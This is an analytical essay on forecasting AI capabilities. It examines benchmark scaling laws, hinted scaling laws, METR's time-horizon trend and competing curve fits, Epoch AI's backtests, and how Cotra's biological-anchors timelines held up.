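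They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are good results, but some of the tests were easy. On one science quiz the larger models scored above 90%, and almost any sensible curve would have predicted their scores closely.

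Another formula, the broken power law, joins two power laws with a smooth bend. It has six free parameters, so it can follow a change of direction that the simpler formula can't. It fitted the smaller models more closely, as we would expect from the extra parameters, but its average error on the larger ones was 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, which suggests that the four extra parameters improved the predictions little or not at all. Krajewski and colleagues also tried predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, with an average error of more than four points. They think that errors in the first step grow in the second.

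The formula was fitted without the runs that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores are noisy. That is reasonable, but it means the formula can predict how fast a score will rise only after it has started rising. Models trained on web text alone stayed near chance on code and maths, so the formula could not be fitted to those scores.

How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasts on the school maths problems. The forecasts were useful only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. A law with separate terms for model size and training data fitted the existing results more closely, but it didn't predict the performance of the model with the most compute much better.

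### Using hints to get a signal from small models

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to use models that score near zero. They make each problem easier by a controlled amount, see how the small models do with different amounts of help, and work out from this how a larger model would do with none.

They give the help in three ways. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or show it the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model that can see the solution influence each word of the answer. In each case a hint level H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling on the scores, their law is an S-shaped function of:

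b₁ × log₁₀(compute) + b₂ × H + b₃

If b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 4, half a unit of hint raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The researchers estimate this exchange rate from small models, then set H to zero and enter the larger model's compute.

They tested the method on Marin's models, the series whose loss Marin had forecast in advance. They used the stronger-model hints and fitted the law to models trained with at most 10^20 operations. The law predicted the 10^23-operation model's score on school maths problems to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

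Across several model families and harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one case, the ordinary curve, fitted to two small models, predicted a score of almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

This is a large improvement, and forecasting across a thousandfold increase in compute is hard. But all of these tests are backtests. The researchers chose the shape of their law after plotting results for all the models, including the large ones it would later predict. Their main comparison also leaves out cases where every model in a family scored above zero, which are the cases where an ordinary curve has the most usable data. The hinted forecast was more accurate in 17 of the 19 remaining comparisons.

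There are two more reasons for some caution. The average error on Marin's models was 10.2 points with only one training run at most of the compute levels, and it fell to 3.3 when the researchers added repeat runs. At long distances on these models, forecasts from one of the two simpler kinds of hint were much too low and forecasts from the other were much too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled.

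The method also needs correct worked solutions to take hints from. These exist for school maths but not for problems that nobody has solved, so a forecaster can't use the method to predict when AI will solve those problems.

### Which benchmarks and formulas get reported

Publishing only the benchmarks where a scaling law works weakens the evidence, just as publishing only the curves that passed a test does. Readers see a perfect record whether the law works on 39% of all tasks or on 90%. Researchers can do this without being dishonest. They may drop a benchmark because the small models score zero on it, or choose popular benchmarks, which may have become popular partly because they separate models of different sizes neatly.

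The formulas were also partly chosen to fit the data. Krajewski and colleagues rejected a plain power law for accuracy because its shape didn't match results on benchmarks such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. They adopted their own formula partly because those results fell roughly on a straight line when plotted on the scale where the formula is a straight line. They then tested it with larger models on the same benchmarks. This was a real check on the two fitted numbers, but a weaker check on the choice of formula than a new benchmark would have been.

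If researchers have tuned a formula to familiar models, it should do worse on unfamiliar ones. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 66 tasks in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They used S-shaped laws to predict each model's accuracy from its true loss, so any error came from the step between loss and accuracy. The average error was 3.56 points. On MMLU, the S-shaped law was off by 3.6 points, while guessing the average score from the training data was off by 3.9. Both the S-shaped law and the broken power law had about four times as much error on new model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones.

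A neural network that Hu and colleagues trained on thousands of past accuracy curves did better, with an average error of 1.99 points. It predicted the rest of each new training run from the first fifth. It has millions of parameters, but they tested it on runs and model families absent from its training data, so its success is more than a close fit to old data. Its task was easier in one way, though, because it never had to predict a model's accuracy from smaller models alone.

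### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

All of these laws depend on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now do much more training afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and whatever led to success is strengthened. In the ten-step example, reinforcement learning might raise the success rate per step from 80% to 95%, which would raise the score from 11% to 60%. Pretraining compute would not change, so a law fitted only to pretraining would predict none of this gain.

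Further training hasn't always mattered this much. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its training on human feedback. But a forecaster can't assume that the next method will have as little effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates what score developers can reach after further training with a given pretraining budget. For 10^24 operations, its estimates include 54% on hard competition maths and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Better training methods can raise those figures even without a larger model.

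Extra computation when a model answers has a similar effect. The simplest way to use it is to let the model try several times and count a success if any attempt is right. With independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. Repeated attempts help in practice only if a person or program can tell which attempt is right.

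The number of attempts changes the scaling law. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the number from one to 10,000, the exponent on training compute rose from about 0.12 to 0.38, so performance improved much faster with scale. Krajewski and colleagues included the number of attempts in their formula for coding tests. They fitted it to smaller models with up to 32 attempts, and its average error on results outside that range was 2.8 points. So forecasters can add answer-time computation to a law if they know how much a future model will use, but they can't predict its effect from a law fitted to single attempts.

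## Can the record of capability trends show which curve will continue?

METR's record of time horizons is strong evidence against the view that AI progress would stall in 2025, and good evidence that METR's first estimate of the growth rate was too low. It helps much less in choosing between steady growth, accelerating growth and an eventual levelling off, because curves of all three kinds fit the past data about equally well.

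### From task results to a trend line

METR lets each AI system try every task several times. The S-shaped curve it fits to the successes and failures is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the system has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, 66% for a four-hour task and 30% for a 48-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is about 71 minutes. These are roughly METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

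METR then plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR calculates the horizons without using release dates. The first fit therefore doesn't force the points onto a line.

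Forecasters rely heavily on METR's trend line. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI 2027 team, which published its scenario in 2025, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### Was the 2025 line confirmed?

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour.

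Opus 4.6 came out a little over eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At seven months per doubling, the time horizon should have grown from one hour to just over three. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had also expected slower progress. So people who expected growth to continue were right, but the seven-month rate was too slow.

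METR had already revised its estimates in January. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave these doubling times:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

People usually summarize the revision as a doubling about every four months, which is the 131-day figure. But the starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the change of tasks does. Five doublings would raise a five-hour horizon to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. They would take 2.7 years at 196 days per doubling, 1.8 years at 131 days and 1.2 years at 89 days.

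The new tasks also account for some of the apparent speed-up. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, even though the AI systems haven't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Both columns of the first row show 196 days, but this does little to confirm the original trend because the two fits were almost bound to agree. METR reused the old horizons of models released before 2023 instead of retesting them, and most of the later models had also been in the earlier fit.

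Several people had noticed signs of faster growth before the revision. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, notes that METR's 2025 report had mentioned a possibly faster trend in 2024, based on only six models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Because the idea of an acceleration was on record before much of the evidence for it arrived, it deserves more credit for the later results than a seven-month line refitted afterwards.

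*METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They used new, harder tasks because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones. Some of the difference between doubling times of four months and 3.6 months may therefore come from the change in tasks rather than a change in AI.

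In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the main contributors to the 2025 paper wrote that its most important numbers were the long-run slope of one doubling every six or seven months and the 2030 date at which that slope would reach a one-month horizon. He thought the paper had done well on both. That assessment now looks generous. If 27 hours on the new tasks is comparable with the older figures, even a return to seven-month doublings would bring a one-month horizon by the middle of 2028.

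The claim that growth "stayed exponential" is also weak if forecasters can change the rate each year, because almost any rising curve looks exponential over a short enough stretch. Superexponential growth should produce estimated doubling times that fall, as from seven months to four and then to 3.6, but a single jump to a faster steady rate would produce much the same pattern, since each new estimate would include more of the fast years.

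### Four curves with the same past

A reanalysis of METR's revised data shows how little past results can tell us about which curve will continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Moss allowed tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty, whereas METR's own fit treats them as equally hard.

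He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability is an exponential in the horizon. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve levels off. These are his average dates for reaching two horizons, with 95% intervals:

| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
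|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates seem to count a month as a calendar month of about 730 hours, instead of the 167 working hours that METR uses. This difference affects comparisons with METR's dates but not the comparison between the curves.

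The four curves' scores on the past data differed by at most about six points of log-likelihood over thousands of task attempts, and Moss considers the curves equally good. The score is a form of leave-one-out cross-validation, which is an easy test for a trend over time, so even a larger gap might not have shown which curve forecasts best.

If the curves fit equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior odds, as Moss notes. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at some date, and the data hardly changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start.

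The gap between the linear and quadratic forecasts grows from ten months for one-month tasks to two years and seven months for 125-year tasks. The one-month forecasts can still help test the curves. On Moss's definition of a month, reaching a one-month horizon before March 2028 would count against the linear curve, and failing to reach one by the end of October 2028 would count against the quadratic.

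A METR staff member replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit those early years well. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. Adding the older models creates a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve follows well.

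The reply was reasonable, because a longer record can rule out curves that a short one can't. But early data help only if the same process produced progress throughout, and the kink suggests that it didn't. Steele and Werndl raise the same worry about past climate data. The kink falls roughly where METR's revised data begin, and Moss prefers to use only those data.

### A plateau that came too early

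In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that the slowdown has already begun. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's original time horizons for 15 leading models. Their curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, so on their fit the gains had already started to shrink.

This kind of curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The best models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes in mid-2025, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

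The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison favors the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimize errors in minutes, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, while the same percentage miss on a four-minute horizon adds only 0.16. METR's method weights both misses equally, so its curve was likely to score badly in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

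The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The paper didn't include the horizon METR published for Claude Opus 4.5 in December. That horizon was 289 minutes on the same version of the tasks, well above the curve's implied ceiling. The interval around the estimate ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours, so this one result didn't refute the curve. Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart of the failed forecast and puts the paper first in a list of wrong predictions that a trend would level off.

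The list contains only failures, so it can't show how often such forecasts go wrong. Ge and colleagues had also said that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The new results are strong evidence against a ceiling near three hours, but hardly any against an S-curve that bends at a month or a year, because such a curve would have predicted nearly the same horizon for Opus 4.6 as an exponential. METR objects to S-curves because, when all the data come from the rising part, tiny changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously.

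Ge and colleagues' other model treats a system's horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can keep growing roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last curve flattens.

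Astral Codex Ten describes a similar history for the airspeed record, which propellers, turbojets and ramjets each raised in turn. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. If AI works like this, a smooth trend shows that new techniques have arrived in time so far, but not that another will. Ge and colleagues' fit put the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026, but METR's November results show no slowdown.

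When there is no theory of what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In one version, the chance that a trend of age T ends within the next s years is s / (T + s). A trend that began in 2019 was about seven years old in 2026, so this formula gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two years.

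The forecast from Lindy's law depends on which trend we apply it to. The faster growth that began around 2024 was only about two years old, so the law gives it a 50% chance of ending within two years. Lindy's law is a sensible way to set prior odds when we know very little, but the choice of starting date affects its forecast as much as it affects METR's doubling time.

### A backtest of eight curves

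The comparisons by Moss and by Ge and colleagues mostly measure fit to known data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a fairer comparison in April by backtesting eight curves. After each round of predictions, it added one more data point to the fit, until the record ended. This method, called an expanding window, mimics a forecaster who updates her curve with every new release.

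Epoch applied the test to four measures:

- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of its own that combines many benchmarks
- an index built from several maths benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

The paper's main measure, chosen in advance, was the curves' errors over the following six months, although it also calculated errors over other periods. It reported results for all eight curves and prepared the data in four ways, which answers much of the usual worry about choices made after seeing the data.

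On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward predicted worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The exception was WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on training for those conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

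The three measures on which progress sped up cover many of the same AI systems and mostly test maths and programming, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which lets developers use reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The best curve overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The split has a good explanation, because developers changed their training methods at about the time reasoning models arrived. But Epoch thought of the split after those models' results were known.

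For the METR data, the earliest test starts from January 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of these reasoning models, in September 2024. A forecaster in January could have fitted a straight line, a quadratic or another standard shape, but she couldn't have fitted a separate line to reasoning models or known that the next leading systems would belong on it. The pair of lines therefore accommodates the change rather than predicts it, even though Epoch scored it on later data points.

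The split could still be right, and it now yields real predictions. If the two lines are right, reasoning models will keep improving at the same steady rate until something else changes, whereas an accelerating curve implies that the rate will keep rising. Several accelerating curves also did well in the backtest, so Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The backtest is good evidence that progress sped up, but it gives little reason to expect another speedup.

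### Does the method produce the exponential by itself?

A more basic objection is that METR's method would turn almost any steady improvement into an exponential. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) makes this objection by claiming that accuracy on HCAST, METR's main set of tasks, is enough to predict the trend.

Suppose a test has ten tasks that take about a minute, ten that take two minutes, ten that take four, and so on. When systems solve the tasks in order of length, one that solves ten more than its predecessor has twice the horizon. If systems solve ten more tasks every year, the score rises in a straight line and the horizon doubles every year. A METR employee accepts much of this in a comment on *How to game the METR plot*. He says many curves for the chance of success would give the same trend, because the tasks' lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and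 the raw scores have risen steadily.

But the trend could still have failed. If scores had stopped rising in 2025, the horizon would have stopped growing too. It also wasn't inevitable that AI systems would find longer tasks harder. On METR's own software tasks, how long a task takes humans is strongly linked to AI success, but METR found only a weak link on video-understanding tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian note. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success on them.

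The even spacing of the tasks doesn't create the exponential trend either. If METR added a hundred more one-hour tasks to the test, every system's overall score would change, but its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, should stay about the same. The spacing explains why the horizon and the raw score follow such similar trends. The horizon's growth also depends on how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer.

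Nguyen and Fithian measured that relationship on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let the data determine the curve instead of assuming that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the standard method on all twelve measures. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

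They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. So the horizons have grown exponentially because ability has grown at a fairly steady pace and each doubling of task length has added a roughly similar amount of difficulty over most of the range.

METR's older tasks stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise with task length in the same way beyond that. If a month's work is little harder for an AI system than a week's, its time horizon could rise sharply without any change in the pace of AI research. If long projects are much harder, perhaps because they require working with other people, the horizon's growth could slow while ability keeps growing steadily. A perfect fit up to 30 hours wouldn't help us decide between these possibilities.

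### Errors in the horizons and in the growth rate

Estimates of a single model's horizon are very imprecise. METR (2026) tried several reasonable curves for the success rate of Opus 4.6 and got 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. When it left out the public tasks, the horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on five long public tasks. In late 2025, shash42 counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could change a model's horizon considerably.

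METR also tried replacing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to fit occasional failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply on hard ones.

Estimates of 80% horizons are even less certain. Moss calculated that METR's were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave results about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that much of the disagreement came from tasks whose human completion times had been estimated rather than measured.

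The growth rate has held up much better. In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

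Both results are possible because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. If all the horizons were 2.3 times too high, the corrected line would reach any given horizon 1.2 doublings later, or about five months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. This delay is small compared with the gaps between Moss's curves.

An error that grows with task length is much more serious. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the estimated human times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for the longest ones, the horizon really rose from 1 hour to 8 hours, which is three doublings, or one every 5.3 months. A quarter of the apparent growth rate then comes from the error.

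METR's data can't rule this out. In the January revision, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the rest take. METR's January note includes a colleague's warning that errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Skilled people finish faster, so this would make long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the growth.

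The robustness check is good evidence that the measured growth rate doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice in the analysis. But it doesn't count as a successful forecast, because every version of the analysis used the same AI attempts at the same tasks. If those tasks are unrepresentative, every version will have the same flaw.

### Growth on other kinds of work

Other kinds of work can have very different horizons. According to the January note, horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked AI systems to design evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful. The systems also graded philosophical arguments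 less well than people did.

AI can have a shorter time horizon on some kinds of work and still improve at them just as fast. If its horizon on one kind of work is 64 times shorter but doubles at the same rate, it will reach any given horizon six doublings later, which is about two years at four months per doubling. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields with very different horizons, which gives some support to the assumption of equal growth rates.

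In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that growth is also slower on real work. He compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google for how their staff use AI on research. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI's figure widened between June and October 2026.

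The extrapolated horizons in Naam's comparison come from converting scores on Epoch's index, so some of the gap may reflect the conversion. Four months is also a short time to measure a growth rate. But if the gap is widening, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend won't correct it for real work. A forecaster could then choose the right curve for METR's tasks and still predict that AI will be able to do a researcher's job years before it can.

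## Which parts of the compute-anchored timelines were confirmed?

Forecasters used computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive long before anyone could plot time horizons. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated, from what scientists knew about the retina, that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI (roughly, AI as capable as a person) to arrive at about the same time. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts this forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique of such predictions. He says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI didn't arrive when Moravec expected.

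Moravec's hardware forecast, made two decades ahead, was accurate to within two years. But computers would have improved just as fast even if strong AI needed a billion times more computation than he thought, so this accuracy gave little support to his date for strong AI.

In 1999 Moravec moved his date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure.

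### How Cotra got from brains to a date

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation that a brain uses while it runs. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much it would take to train a transformative model, which is usually a far larger number. Her main formula is:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. P is the model's number of parameters, and K and α convert P into the number of training examples the model needs. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the number of subjective seconds in each example.

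Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and P on about 3 × 10^14. With α at about 0.8, a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many examples. H was her biggest source of uncertainty. H is 1 if a model can learn from one-second examples. If it has to work for a day before it gets useful feedback, H is 86,400 and the requirement is that many times as large. H differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished system can do.

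She used the formula for three hypotheses about the requirement and added three that start from other facts of biology:

| Hypothesis | Basis for the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 (10^24 operations), times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Short horizon | The formula, with examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
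| Medium horizon | The formula, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The formula, with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons (10^41 operations) | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% |

The weights are her own judgements. The median requirement rises from about 10^31 operations with a short horizon to about 10^38 with a long one. For the evolution figure, she assumed that our average ancestor was something like a nematode worm. A population of 10^21 worms, each performing 10^4 operations per second for 10^16 seconds, would perform 10^41 operations in total.

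Cotra also tested her estimates of the compute requirement against the fact that nobody had built transformative AI by 2020. The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10^23 operations. If that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything lower and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one's, but it hardly changed the others. Those hypotheses all implied that nobody would have built transformative AI by 2020, so its absence couldn't help her choose between them.

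These requirements, combined with her forecasts of algorithms, prices and spending, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of her report.

### Spending, prices and algorithms

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviews Cotra's forecasts using figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model by Tom Davidson. The report card compares Davidson's assumptions with measurements by Epoch AI. Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute requirement but also modelled how AI would speed up AI research, as AI Futures Project explains.

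Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, and that they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They deserve credit for this, because companies could easily have refused to spend so much. How close they were depends on what we compare the error with. Davidson's settings imply that spending on training would at first grow about 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates about 2.5-fold. After five years, the faster rate gives about four times as much spending. That is a large error for a spending forecast, but it is small compared with the range of Cotra's compute requirements, which spans more than ten orders of magnitude.

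The serious error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Alexander says that Cotra expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more productive each year, and that the measured gain was about 200%, or threefold. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this component than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to reach the same performance. Across their six models, the computation needed halved roughly every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra reduced this rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities of a transformative model.

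On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error, and the rest comes from the study. Alexander explains that algorithms seem to improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the obvious gains. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so the curve was a poor guide to the most advanced AI systems even though it fitted its six points well.

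The correction to Cotra's figure is largely a better measurement of past progress that she was already trying to describe in 2020, and doesn't reflect a sudden speedup in algorithms after that. The study behind the threefold figure covers 2012 to 2023, as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out, and most of those years came before her report.

The threefold figure isn't settled. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI, an AI safety research institute, estimates a gain of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. A few models whose developers used unusually large amounts of computation for their results may have inflated this estimate. It also measures how fast the computation needed to match an existing ability falls, whereas Cotra's model needs the rate for an ability that nobody has reached yet, which nobody can measure directly.

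Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. But he also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical computation, which makes about 10.7 when multiplied by the threefold gain from algorithms, so one of these uses of 3.6 may be a slip. Crox says that Davidson's model predicted about 2.5-fold growth in effective compute and that the measured growth was about 12-fold. On Crox's figures, physical computation also grew about twice as fast as Davidson expected, so the forecast for algorithms wasn't the only one that was far off.

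An example shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose the biggest training run of 2020 used 10^23 operations, which is roughly what GPT-3 needed, and that transformative AI requires 10^35. The gap is twelve factors of ten, and with steady growth:

years to close the gap = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

That is 21.6 years at 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. The same calculation for other requirements gives:

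| Operations required, with 2020 algorithms | Years at 3.6-fold | Years at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| 10^35 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| 10^38 | 27.0 | 14.6 |
| 10^41 | 32.4 | 17.5 |

Cotra's model uses a probability distribution over the requirement instead of a single gap, so these aren't her dates. But they show that faster growth also makes the date depend less on the requirement. The first and last rows are 18 years apart at the slower rate and fewer than ten at the faster one.

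This holds only if the growth lasts. A budget of $1 billion that grows 2.5-fold a year passes $9 trillion after ten years, so that growth will have to slow at some point. If it slows before developers reach the requirement, a few extra factors of ten could again mean decades.

### Where the 2030 date comes from

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers, which matches what many people in the field now expect. This match may not show that the model was right apart from a couple of inputs.

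But the measured growth rates alone don't give 2030. In Crox's recalculation, they moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the compute requirement by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. To get the lower figure, he guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (plausibly 1% to 10%), then worked up from those systems using Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes about a million times more effective compute. With both changes the model gives late 2028, and he settled on about 2030 after considering faster and slower scenarios.

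Both changes accommodate what people had learned by 2025. The growth rates are better supported, because Epoch AI measured them for their own sake. But they support the new date only conditionally, in Worrall's sense, because we first need some other reason to think that this much computation is enough. The lower requirement isn't such a reason, because it depends on a rough judgement of what AI could do in 2024, which Crox admits is hard to ground in evidence, and on Davidson's guess about how much further there is to go.

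The revised date's agreement with current opinion adds little confirmation. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the date matches only what people expect, and many of them formed their expectations by looking at the same trends. Cotra's original median of 2052 can't be checked against the outcome yet either, so it hasn't failed in the way that Moravec's 2010 did. Its inputs were wrong, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, but the original date could still turn out about right if progress stalled for twenty years.

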